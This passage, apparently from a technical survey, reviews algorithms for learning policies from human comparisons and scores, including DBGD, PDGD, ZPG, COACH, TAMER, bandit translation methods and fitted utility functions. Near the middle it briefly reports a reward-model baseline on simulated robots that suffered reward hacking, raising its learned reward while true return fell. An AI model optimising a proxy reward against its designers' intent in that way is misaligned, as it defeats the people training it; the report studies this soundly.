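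Wang, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank*, tried to get more use out of old comparisons. Their algorithm stores directions that recently lost and draws new ones at right angles to the worst of them. From these it picks candidates likely to reorder the documents for the current query, because clicks can't distinguish two rankers that produce the same list. It breaks ties by testing the rankers on past queries that had gone badly. On one collection with noisy clicks, it scored 0.383 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.355 for multileaving and 0.319 for DBGD, but multileaving finished ahead on two of the five collections. A drawback is that searching at right angles to a losing direction also rules out its exact opposite. If the direction lost because it was worse, a small step the other way should have been an improvement.

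Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, questioned the whole approach, first by showing that the regret bound doesn't apply to ordinary linear rankers. Doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves every ranking the same, so there is no single best w. Shrinking the weights of two rankers brings them as close together as you like without changing the difference in their quality, so no finite L exists either. Yue and Joachims had kept the weights at length 1 in their search test, but they acknowledged that the bound doesn't cover that case either, because the surface of a sphere isn't convex.

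Oosterhuis and de Rijke then compared DBGD with their own algorithm, Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD), which is closer to an ordinary policy gradient. PDGD turns the document scores into probabilities and samples the ranking from them, one document at a time. It treats a click as a preference for that document over the unclicked ones above it and the next one below. It then moves the weights along the gradient of the probability of ranking the preferred document higher, correcting for the positions at which the documents appeared.

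They ran both for a million simulated searches on three commercial datasets. "Perfect" users click only according to relevance, while "almost random" users click on a completely irrelevant document 40% of the time and on a perfect one 60% of the time. They also gave DBGD an oracle that read off which ranker had the higher NDCG on each query. The final NDCG@10 scores were:

| Method and feedback | Yahoo | MSLR | Istella |
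|---|---|---|---|
| DBGD, oracle | 0.744 | 0.438 | 0.584 |
| DBGD, perfect clicks | 0.730 | 0.426 | 0.554 |
| DBGD, almost random clicks | 0.696 | 0.320 | 0.415 |
| PDGD, perfect clicks | 0.752 | 0.442 | 0.592 |
| PDGD, almost random clicks | 0.730 | 0.420 | 0.563 |

(The almost random users in the table read from the top down and may stop after a click. Users with a different reading pattern gave similar results.)

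The oracle row matters most because even perfect interleaving could only identify the better ranker every time, and DBGD still finished behind PDGD when given that ability. Oosterhuis and de Rijke conclude that a decade of extensions to DBGD had brought no measurable long-term improvement, though they have no theoretical explanation for PDGD's lead. A plausible explanation is that PDGD infers several document preferences from one list and uses derivatives to decide which weights to change, while DBGD gets one bit about a random direction. All the users were simulated, and Oosterhuis and de Rijke were testing their own method, but the gap under noisy clicks is large.

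### Racing candidate policies

An evolution strategy also perturbs parameters, but it handles candidates in batches. It draws each batch from a bell-shaped distribution over parameter vectors, selects the best few, and shifts the distribution towards them. Many such strategies use only the candidates' ranking, not their scores, so they can run on comparisons alone. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used this property in 2013 to adapt evolutionary direct policy search, a method by Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, to preferences between trajectories.

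The difficulty is that comparing policies takes many judgements. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and each pair needs repeated comparisons because a policy's behaviour varies from run to run. At 100 comparisons per pair, one generation would take 4,500. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduce this number with a race, which stops comparing a pair once the result is clear enough and concentrates further comparisons on close contests.

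A common stopping rule in races uses Hoeffding's inequality. After n independent comparisons, the observed share of wins is within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the margin is 30 percentage points after 20 comparisons. A policy that has won 17 of 20, or 85%, is very likely better, so the race can stop comparing that pair. A policy that wins 55% of the time needs about 740 comparisons before the margin shrinks to 5 points. A race that checks its results repeatedly needs slightly wider margins. The method doesn't need a full ranking, because the order of policies that are clearly among the best few doesn't matter.

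When preferences are circular, a race between policies may have no single winner. In 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore targeted the Smith set, the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside the group, and proved that their search can approximate it. If three policies beat one another in a circle and each beats all the rest, those three are the Smith set.

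Racing saves the most judgements when the candidates differ a lot. As the search nears a good policy, the candidates become more alike, most contests approach 50–50, and each generation needs more judgements.

### Estimating how much better a perturbation is

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, returned to random perturbations as a way to avoid training a reward model. "Zeroth-order" means that a method uses only the values of a function, not its derivatives. Where DBGD asks only whether the perturbed policy won, their algorithm, ZPG, also estimates by how much. One update works as follows:

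1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and form the perturbed policy θ + μv, where μ is the exploration step.
2. Run both policies to get N pairs of trajectories, one from each policy.
3. Show each pair to M judges and record the share p that prefers the perturbed policy's trajectory. Keep p slightly away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each p into a difference in return with the inverse of the link function. For the logistic link, this is log(p/(1 − p)).
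5. Average the N differences, multiply by d/μ and by v, and take a step along the result.

If 600 of 1,000 judges prefer the perturbed trajectory, for example, the estimated difference in return is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single judge would give a p of 0 or 1, for which the logarithm is infinite, so step 3 needs both the panel and the limits on p. Averaging the differences over many pairs estimates the difference between the two policies' expected returns. If the perturbed policy is worse, this average is negative and the step goes in the direction opposite to the perturbation, whereas DBGD would leave the parameters unchanged.

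ZPG allows the return to be any bounded function of the whole trajectory, so the judges' opinion doesn't have to be a sum over individual steps. The environment can be random. However, the designer must know the link function, and the expected return must change smoothly with the parameters. Zhang and Ying prove that the average squared length of the gradient at the policies visited is at most of order

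Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the length of a trajectory and T the number of updates. As all three terms shrink, so does the gradient, but the policy may reach only a local optimum. Bringing the squared length down to ε takes a number of judgements of order d⁸H³/ε⁵, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by 256. It is an upper bound, and the algorithm may do much better, but it offers little reassurance for large networks.

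The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, some with random rewards or penalties. An agent moved for 20 steps, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each action in each square. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94. A reward model combined with PPO, a widely used policy gradient optimiser, reached 1.80. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to comparisons, ended at −4.13 with a fixed set of comparisons and at 1.71 with fresh ones. Its usual derivation assumes that actions have predictable results, so this environment was hard for it.

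ZPG's lead over the reward model is small, given confidence intervals of ±0.09. It grew to about 0.4 when the simulated judges followed a different link function, but ZPG used the correct function in that test while the reward model used the wrong one. Each ZPG update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judges per pair, or a million judgements, whereas the simulated backflip took about 900 in total. ZPG still did well with a much smaller panel of judges, though its progress became less steady. Zhang and Ying name the number of queries as a limitation and suggest replacing the human judges with an AI judge.

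### Doing without the link function

Nobody knows the link function for real people. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removed the need for it by once again using only which policy won. The algorithm perturbs the policy along a direction v, compares it with the current one N times, and takes a majority vote. If the perturbed policy wins, the parameters move along v, and if it loses, they move the same distance along −v.

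This works because a small perturbation v changes the policy's expected return V by an amount with the same sign as ∇V·v. Moving along v when that product is positive and along −v when it is negative always gives a step with a positive component along the gradient. With a single comparison, the method is almost DBGD, except that it draws v from a normal distribution instead of the unit sphere and also learns from losses by stepping away from losing rivals. In the example with one weight, stepping away from losing rivals would double the average step from 0.038 to 0.076.

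The link function can now be any smooth, symmetric, increasing function with a positive slope at zero, but the majority may favour the policy with the lower average return. Suppose policy A earns 1 in nine runs out of ten and −20 in the tenth, while policy B always earns 0. A's average is −1.1, so B is better. But under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 66% of comparisons, because it usually earns slightly more than B and the −20 run counts as only one loss. ZPG can in principle correct for this, because it uses a known link function to convert a lopsided vote into a large difference in return.

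Zhang and Ying's remedy is to have the judge compare batches of D trajectories by their average return. The difference in expected return that might go undetected then shrinks roughly as H/√D. They concede that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately. The exploration step μ also needs care, because two nearly identical policies are hard to tell apart and two very different ones say little about the local gradient. With a good choice of μ, the average length of the gradient is at most of order

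√d × ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D )

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε_D is the difference that may go undetected with batches of size D. A judge who notices small differences has a larger σ′(0), which reduces the middle term.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a program judging one pair of trajectories between updates. All methods started from a policy trained to imitate expert data. When the judge used the logistic link, ZPG had the highest return on HalfCheetah, 1,734 against 1,589 for Sign-SZPO, and the two were nearly level on Hopper. When the judge used a linear link but ZPG still assumed a logistic one, ZPG's return on HalfCheetah fell to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO scored 1,542. On Hopper, ZPG scored 2,831 and Sign-SZPO scored 3,006. ZPG performed fairly well despite the mismatch because assuming the wrong link changes the length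 of its steps but usually not their direction.

These policies were small neural networks with several thousand parameters, for which a random direction has a cosine of little more than 0.01 with the gradient. It is encouraging that perturbation worked at all, although it had a head start from the imitation policy, and both robots' movements are mostly deterministic, which makes single comparisons unusually reliable. The reward model with PPO did far worse, scoring 9 on HalfCheetah and 195 on Hopper with the logistic judge. Zhang and Ying attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy kept raising the learned reward while its true return fell below that of the imitation policy. But each update used only one pair of trajectories, which also left little opportunity to benefit from the reward model's main advantage, its ability to score trajectories that nobody has judged.

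## Weighting the policy update by a person's feedback

Unlike the perturbation methods, REINFORCE uses the policy's derivatives, which take little extra work to compute when the policy is a neural network. The number that multiplies ∇log π(a | s; θ) can come from a person's judgement, either as a score given while the learner acts or as a comparison of two outputs, so there is no need to fit a reward function first.

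### Scores from a trainer who watches

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) trained the controller of a simulated artificial arm from a person's live feedback. A myoelectric prosthesis converts electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement. Every 5 milliseconds, the policy took the muscle signals and joint angles as input and sampled elbow and wrist speeds from separate bell curves with adjustable means and widths. A person watched the arm on a screen, with the target position drawn over it, and pressed a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a key press, the reward was 0.

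Key presses are rare compared with 200 decisions a second, so Pilarski and colleagues used an actor-critic method. The critic learns V(s), the reward to expect from state s onwards, and at every step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the policy shifts the mean towards the speed it has just tried. If δ is negative, the mean shifts away. When the critic's estimates are accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. The policy also keeps learning between key presses, because moving to a state with a higher V counts as good news in itself.

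Training took 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the person's time. On muscle signals recorded on a different day, the arm followed its targets for most of the test. The test was small, with one able-bodied subject and three arm positions, and training covered each joint separately before combining them.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had used the same kind of signal differently. It argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when scoring it, so the learner needn't add up future scores. The method, TAMER, fits a function that predicts the trainer's score for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores steps without a score, since the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reported that the learner cleared more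 than 50 lines on average by its third game of Tetris, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to deep networks.

TAMER has no policy gradient. It works best if the same behaviour always earns the same score, but Knox and Stone suspected that scores would change because trainers probably raise their standards as the learner improves. They hadn't tested this.

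### Praise that depends on what the learner already does

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to teach a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain green squares. After each step, the worker set a slider anywhere from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

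The experimenters had programmed the dog's movements in advance. In the first two runs, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that took an unnecessary detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the workers saw the same first step. But they gave that step an average score of +9.8 after a bad dog, −18.3 after an alright dog and −10.8 after a good one. The score after a bad dog differed significantly from the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

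People praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement and punish it when it isn't. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), behaves similarly, because V rises as the policy improves. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore put the trainer's score f where the advantage stood:

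Δθ = α f ∇log π(a | s; θ)

with α as the step size. They called the algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In the prosthesis controller, the person supplied r and the critic computed δ. In COACH, the person's score takes the place of δ, and no critic is necessary. If f equals the advantage on average, the policy gradient theorem applies and the policy converges to a local optimum.

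The dog experiment supports only a weaker version of that condition. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, yet the people who rated this dog gave the harshest average score. Perhaps they judged the step partly against the route they wanted, not just against the dog's past behaviour. An error in the feedback that is the same for every action in a state acts as a baseline and does no harm, but one that varies between actions biases the gradient. Trainers also can't see the policy's probabilities, so they have to guess them from what the learner does. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH, despite the "convergent" in its name, can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH,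 and proved that it converges under all three.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, used a games controller to give +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH credited each score to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave progressively smaller shares to the actions before it. For +1 and −1, the share halved with roughly every half second further back. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence of actions.

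The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three, such as following a ball, but not the two that the trainer taught in stages. In one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally gave feedback of +4. TAMER couldn't apply the feedback to such a long history, and it also tended to forget what it had learned.

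The forgetting comes from treating a score as a value to predict. MacGlashan and colleagues gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after one reward for this, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicts 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 pulls the prediction for staying down, possibly below 6. In COACH, any positive score makes the rewarded action more likely.

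This is good evidence that the mechanism works on a physical robot, but weaker evidence that COACH beats TAMER in general, because the results are qualitative and the only trainer knew how COACH used the scores.

### Asking which of two translations is better

A live score is still a number, and a comparison doesn't supply one. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) addressed this by treating the pair being compared as the policy's output.

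For an input sentence x, their translation system gives each possible output y a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x, y)), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the translation and w their weights. Call this distribution p_w. The system draws y₁ from p_w and y₂ from p₋w, the same distribution with the sign of every weight reversed. So y₁ is likely to be a translation that the system rates highly, and y₂ one that it rates poorly. The loss Δ(y₁, y₂) is 1 if the person finds y₁ worse than y₂, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the expected loss, whose gradient is

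∇L(w) = E[ Δ(y₁, y₂) × ( φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) − m(x) ) ]

Here m(x) is the average of φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) over all the pairs the system could draw for x. The expression in the inner brackets is the derivative of the log-probability of drawing this pair, so the formula is REINFORCE with pairs as actions and a loss in place of a reward. Each round, the system draws one pair, gets one judgement, and moves w a small step against the estimate. When the person agrees with the system's ordering, the loss is 0 and w stays the same.

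In the smallest case, there are two possible translations, A and B, and B is better. A single feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, and w starts at 0, so all four ordered pairs are equally likely. Only the pair with y₁ = A and y₂ = B has a loss. For that pair, the inner bracket is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so a step size of 0.1 changes w to −0.1. The probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.475, and the expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.226.

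Bringing the squared length of the gradient down to ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The number of weights doesn't appear in this bound, whereas the bound for a comparable perturbation method also grows in proportion to the number of weights. This difference matters for a translation system with about 200,000 active features, although the constants left out of both bounds may still depend on the task.

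Sokolov and colleagues tested the method by adapting a French-to-English translation system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. A program made the judgements using BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The system started at 26.5, and a system built for news scored 28.3. Learning from comparisons raised the score to 27.3 after 115,000 rounds, while learning from a numerical score for one translation per round raised it to 26.7 after 370,000.

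Sokolov and colleagues attribute the system's faster learning from one bit of feedback than from a number to lower noise. The pairwise gradient estimates had about an eighth of the variance when both methods used the same step size. On a second task, finding noun phrases, the pairwise method again needed fewer rounds but finished with a slightly lower score, 0.914 against 0.923. It worked best on that task when the feedback included the size of the difference. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the pairwise objective to neural translation, where the network samples its output word by word.

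### Noisy raters and an enormous choice of actions

A person who rates a finished translation doesn't mark which words were wrong. For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs, and the learner gets a rating for one of them. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, treated each word as an action and the sentence so far as the state. A second network predicts the final rating from the source sentence and the words so far. If R is the rating and V(y₁…yₜ₋₁) the prediction just before word yₜ, the update is

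Δθ = α Σₜ ( R − V(y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ∇log π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x; θ)

An earlier attempt used a critic that estimated a separate value for every possible next word, but it didn't produce reasonable results. Such a critic tends to overestimate the value of words the policy rarely tries. Predicting one value per partial sentence avoids this because that value is an average over possible next words, and rare words hardly affect it.

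Nguyen and colleagues then asked how much inconsistency in human ratings this method could tolerate. They took 7,200 translations that several people had scored, and measured how widely individual scores varied around the average. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get individual scores anywhere from 20 to 80. They simulated human ratings by adding noise of this size to BLEU scores.

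With noiseless ratings, one pass over 167,000 German sentences raised the average score of the sampled translations by 2.8 points, and one pass over 165,000 Chinese sentences raised it by 1.1. On separate test sentences, the gains were 1.8 and 0.9. Noise comparable to that in human ratings reduced the gain on the sampled translations by about 30%. Coarse ratings did less harm. Six levels worked as well as a continuous score, and even ratings of just 0 or 1 improved the score by at least a point. Consistently harsh or generous raters also did little harm unless they were extremely harsh.

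*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) describes an earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translations using 148,000 customer ratings on a five-star scale. The attempt failed, although the same methods worked with simulated ratings, and the researchers blamed unreliable judgements. The noise in the simulated ratings was random and independent, so it averaged out over many ratings. Customers' errors can be systematic, for example when they give a translation one star because the product looks expensive, and systematic errors don't average out.

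### What one judgement per update costs

The number of judgements is the number of updates times the judgements per update. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 64 sentences, so 167,000 ratings were enough for about 2,600 updates. At ten seconds per rating, that is 464 hours of work, or nearly twelve full-time weeks, to improve an already well-trained system by two or three points. At the same rate, the 115,000 comparisons in the French experiment would take about 320 hours.

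A live trainer can give one score for many decisions, but has to watch the agent act. Two minutes with the TurtleBot covered about 3,600 decisions, which was enough because the policy was simple and used hand-built image features. Deep networks like those of Christiano and colleagues may need 1,000 hours of experience, which would take a trainer 25 working weeks to watch. Training the network before the person arrives can reduce this time, so Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, added an unsupervised pretraining phase to their deep version of COACH.

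REINFORCE wastes feedback mainly by using each judgement for only one update. It averages over the behaviour of the current policy, and after an update the old ratings apply to the behaviour of a slightly different policy. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the gain from keeping old ratings. They had 16 students rate 800 translations of German talks on a five-point scale. Raising the probability of the logged translations in proportion to their ratings improved BLEU from 27.0 to 27.5. When they instead trained a network to predict the ratings, and used its predictions on new translations to train the translation system, BLEU rose to 28.1.

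The extra gain can't be attributed to the ratings alone, because Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the predictor on 90,000 translations with automatic scores to keep it from memorising 800 examples. These translations made up about 80% of its training batches. Both results are also well below the 32.5 that the system reached with unlimited noiseless feedback.

### Ratings against comparisons

Comparing is usually considered easier than rating. To test whether it also makes people more consistent, Kreutzer and colleagues had 14 other students compare the same 800 translations in 400 pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

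| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not possible |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Correlation of the learned predictor with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
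| BLEU after training on the predictor (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them, and their comparisons were somewhat more self-consistent, though the difference in consistency wasn't statistically significant. Agreement between raters was almost the same for both methods. It became higher for ratings once Kreutzer and colleagues standardised them by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's own spread. This corrects for some raters giving mostly fours and others mostly twos. Comparisons can't be corrected this way, and judging two translations about equal doesn't show whether both are good or both are terrible.

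The experiment even gave comparisons an advantage, because the researchers chose pairs that differed clearly in quality, whereas two samples from the same policy are often harder to tell apart. But it also put comparisons at a disadvantage, since 800 translations gave the rating predictor 800 different examples and the comparison predictor only 400. The low correlations for both predictors suggest that there was too little data to show which kind of feedback is better in larger quantities. Two years later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) still objected that researchers were promoting pairwise preferences for summarisation and language modelling without having evaluated the reliability of those preferences.

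Scoring one output is also less work for a person than comparing two. A user of a translation service may give a translation some stars but is unlikely to read a second one just to help train the system. Someone watching a robot can score it without stopping it, while a comparison requires two recordings.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, try to keep that convenience and still get comparisons. They started from GUIDE (Lingyu Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which a person continuously scores a learner between −1 and 1 while it plays a simple video game. After five or ten minutes the person leaves, and a network trained to predict the scores takes over the scoring. In the recorded scores of 50 people, Ji and Chen found that almost identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times, especially in the two games that required exploration.

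Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that the same person gave within about five seconds of each other. Each roughly five-second window holds ten short clips, which form 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score in each pair counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the scoring range, the pair counts as a tie. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the pairs into a reward.

Suppose that early in a treasure hunt a person gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still. Later, expecting more, the same person gives −0.1 for exploring and 0.5 for heading to the treasure. A network trained to predict the scores will predict about 0.25 for exploring, barely more than the 0.2 for standing still. The comparisons record only that exploring beat standing still and that heading to the treasure beat exploring, so they give a consistent ranking.

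The same change of standards is useful for COACH, which applies each score only once, immediately, while the person's reference point still matches the policy. A reward model has to fit early and late scores together, so the moving reference point becomes noise. Comparing neighbouring scores cancels most of this noise.

With the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained on the share of votes. This version beat GUIDE in every game with either group, and in two games it also beat a reward hand-designed by experts. Removing the five-second window or the ties made the results worse.

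These results don't necessarily conflict with those from translation. Kreutzer and colleagues' students judged a fixed set of translations, so there was no improving learner to shift their standards, and one correction per rater could remove much of the bias. In the games, standards shifted within minutes, and one correction per person would not have accounted for that. But nobody in the Pref-GUIDE experiment compared two clips. The 45 pairs in a window contain no information beyond the ten scores, so the experiment shows a better way to use ratings. It doesn't show whether the same people would have taught the learner more in the same ten minutes by making comparisons.

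## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

An algorithm can reuse comparisons by fitting a utility function to all those collected so far and refitting it whenever a new answer arrives. Between answers, it can use the function to score new trajectories without asking anyone. *APRIL* (2018), a paper on learning to summarise texts from a user's preferences, fits a ranking function for this reason instead of updating the policy directly from each answer. Old comparisons stay useful after the policy changes because a preference for one trajectory over another still holds, provided that the judge's standards haven't changed.

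### From features to scores

Most of the early methods described a trajectory τ by a list of numbers, its features ψ(τ), and used a utility that is linear in them:

U(τ) = w·ψ(τ) = w₁ψ₁(τ) + w₂ψ₂(τ) + …

The algorithm has to find the weights w. If the person preferred τ₁ to τ₂, the weights should make the gap between the two utilities positive:

d = w·(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂))

Suppose the features of a walking robot's run are the metres it covered and the number of times it stumbled. The person preferred a run that was one metre longer and had two fewer stumbles, so the feature difference is (1, −2). With both weights at zero, the gap is 0 and the Bradley–Terry model gives this answer a probability p of 50%. The gradient of log p with respect to the weights is (1 − p) times the feature difference, or (0.5, −1). A step size of 0.1 changes the weights to (0.05, −0.1). The gap is now 0.05 × 1 + (−0.1)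 × (−2) = 0.25, and the predicted probability of the same answer rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), about 56%.

These weights already rank runs that nobody has compared. A run of 4 metres with 3 stumbles scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and a run of 3 metres without a stumble scores 0.15. But the weights are partly a guess, because the update divided the credit between the two features in proportion to their differences, and the person may have cared only about distance. To correct a wrong guess, the algorithm would need other comparisons, for instance between two runs of equal length with different numbers of stumbles.

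### How the losses treat mistakes

To fit many comparisons at once, the algorithm minimises a total loss, which charges each comparison according to its gap d. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists several losses, of which three matter most here. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. The probit loss uses the cumulative normal curve Φ in the same way. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), comes from the ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM), an algorithm that tries to make every preferred trajectory win by a margin of at least 1. With the noise level of the probit model set so that the loss is −log Φ(d), they compare as follows:

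| Gap d | Hinge | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| −5 | 6 | 5.01 | 15.1 |

The last row is a comparison in which the person apparently chose a much worse trajectory. The hinge and logistic losses grow in proportion to the size of such a mistake, while the probit loss grows roughly with its square, so a single misclick can badly distort a probit fit. A loss that counted the violated comparisons would penalize every mistake equally, but it is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient.

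The losses also differ when answers contradict each other. Suppose a person compares the same two trajectories four times and prefers the first one three times. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, which reproduces the 75% win rate. If the first trajectory won 99 times out of 100, the best gap would be log 99, or about 4.6. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 in both cases, so the fitted gap shows which trajectory the person prefers but not how consistently.

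Jain and colleagues used an even simpler rule in 2013 to plan a robot arm's movements. After each correction from the user, they added a fixed multiple of the feature difference to the weights. This amounts to using the loss −d, so an answer the algorithm already predicts confidently moves the weights as far as a surprising one.

How a loss handles errors matters in practice. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that includes experiments with annotated chess games, Wirth (2017) concludes that noise is the biggest problem with human preferences.

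### The missing zero and the missing scale

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. Subtracting a baseline cancels a constant added to every trajectory's utility, but a constant added to every step can bias the policy toward longer or shorter trajectories if their lengths differ.

Suppose people compare clips of 50 steps. Adding 1 to the utility of every step adds 50 to both clips, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But if a training run ends when the robot falls, a run of 1,000 steps gains 1,000 and a run of 100 steps gains 100, so the added constant rewards staying upright. Subtracting 1 from every step would reward falling early. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, so the designer has to resolve the ambiguity another way, for example by giving all training runs the same length.

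The scale is undetermined for a different reason. If weights w are consistent with every answer, then 2w doubles every gap and lowers the logistic loss on every comparison. Larger multiples lower the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. In the walking example, repeated updates on the single comparison would push the gap from 0.25 towards infinity, at an ever slower rate.

The ranking SVM avoids this by also charging for large weights. It minimises

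½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − dᵢ)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and C sets how much violated margins matter. With C = 1, the walking example gives weights of (0.2, −0.4), which make the gap exactly 1, and there the fit stops. Other methods fix the length of w at 1 or start from a probability distribution that favours small weights.

Contradictory answers also limit the scale. When a trajectory wins three times out of four, the logistic fit stops at a utility gap of 1.1, so the gap measures the difference in quality relative to the judge's inconsistency. If the judge never contradicts the model, the penalty alone sets the scale. Doubling a utility doesn't change which policy is best, but it doubles the policy gradient, so the same step size moves the policy twice as far.

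### Scoring the whole trajectory or every step

Features of a whole trajectory can describe anything about it, such as its highest point or how close it ended to a target. REINFORCE and evolution strategies can use a utility based on such features because they need only one number per run. Most standard reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state recursively, as the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. They therefore need a utility U(s, a) for each step that depends only on the current state and action. With a per-step utility, an algorithm can compute advantages, learn from unfinished runs and reuse steps recorded under older policies.

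If each step has features φ(s, a), the utility of a trajectory is

U(τ) = Σₜ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) = w·Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

The trajectory's features are now the sums of its step features, and the fitting procedure stays the same. Wirth and colleagues note that the methods they survey leave out the discount factor here, because a judge shouldn't have to consider how much less a late step counts than an early one. A per-step utility doesn't depend on how the environment behaves, so it is easier to transfer to another environment.

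The fit assigns credit to individual steps by using the overlap between trajectories. Suppose one robot goes through a doorway and then a puddle, another goes through the same doorway and then across dry floor, and the person prefers the second. The doorway adds the same utility to both totals and cancels, so the preference affects only the utilities of the puddle and the floor. When two trajectories of several hundred steps have little in common, one preference gives almost no information about any particular step, so the algorithm needs many overlapping comparisons.

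Fitting a utility function this way assumes that the judge adds up the values of individual steps, and that a step's value depends on earlier events only if the state records them. The chemotherapy rule of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which compared treatments partly by peak toxicity, breaks this assumption. Suppose one patient has a toxicity of 1 in each of six months, and another has a toxicity of 3 in one month and 0 in the rest. A judge who compares peaks prefers the first treatment, but a utility that subtracts each month's toxicity gives −6 to the first and −3 to the second. Squaring each month's toxicity ranks this pair correctly, at −6 against −9, but it would also prefer the single bad month to six months at a toxicity of 2, despite their lower peak. The designer can solve the problem by including the highest toxicity so far in the state and subtracting each increase in it from the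 utility, but only after someone realises that the judge cares about peaks.

### Ranking robot behaviours

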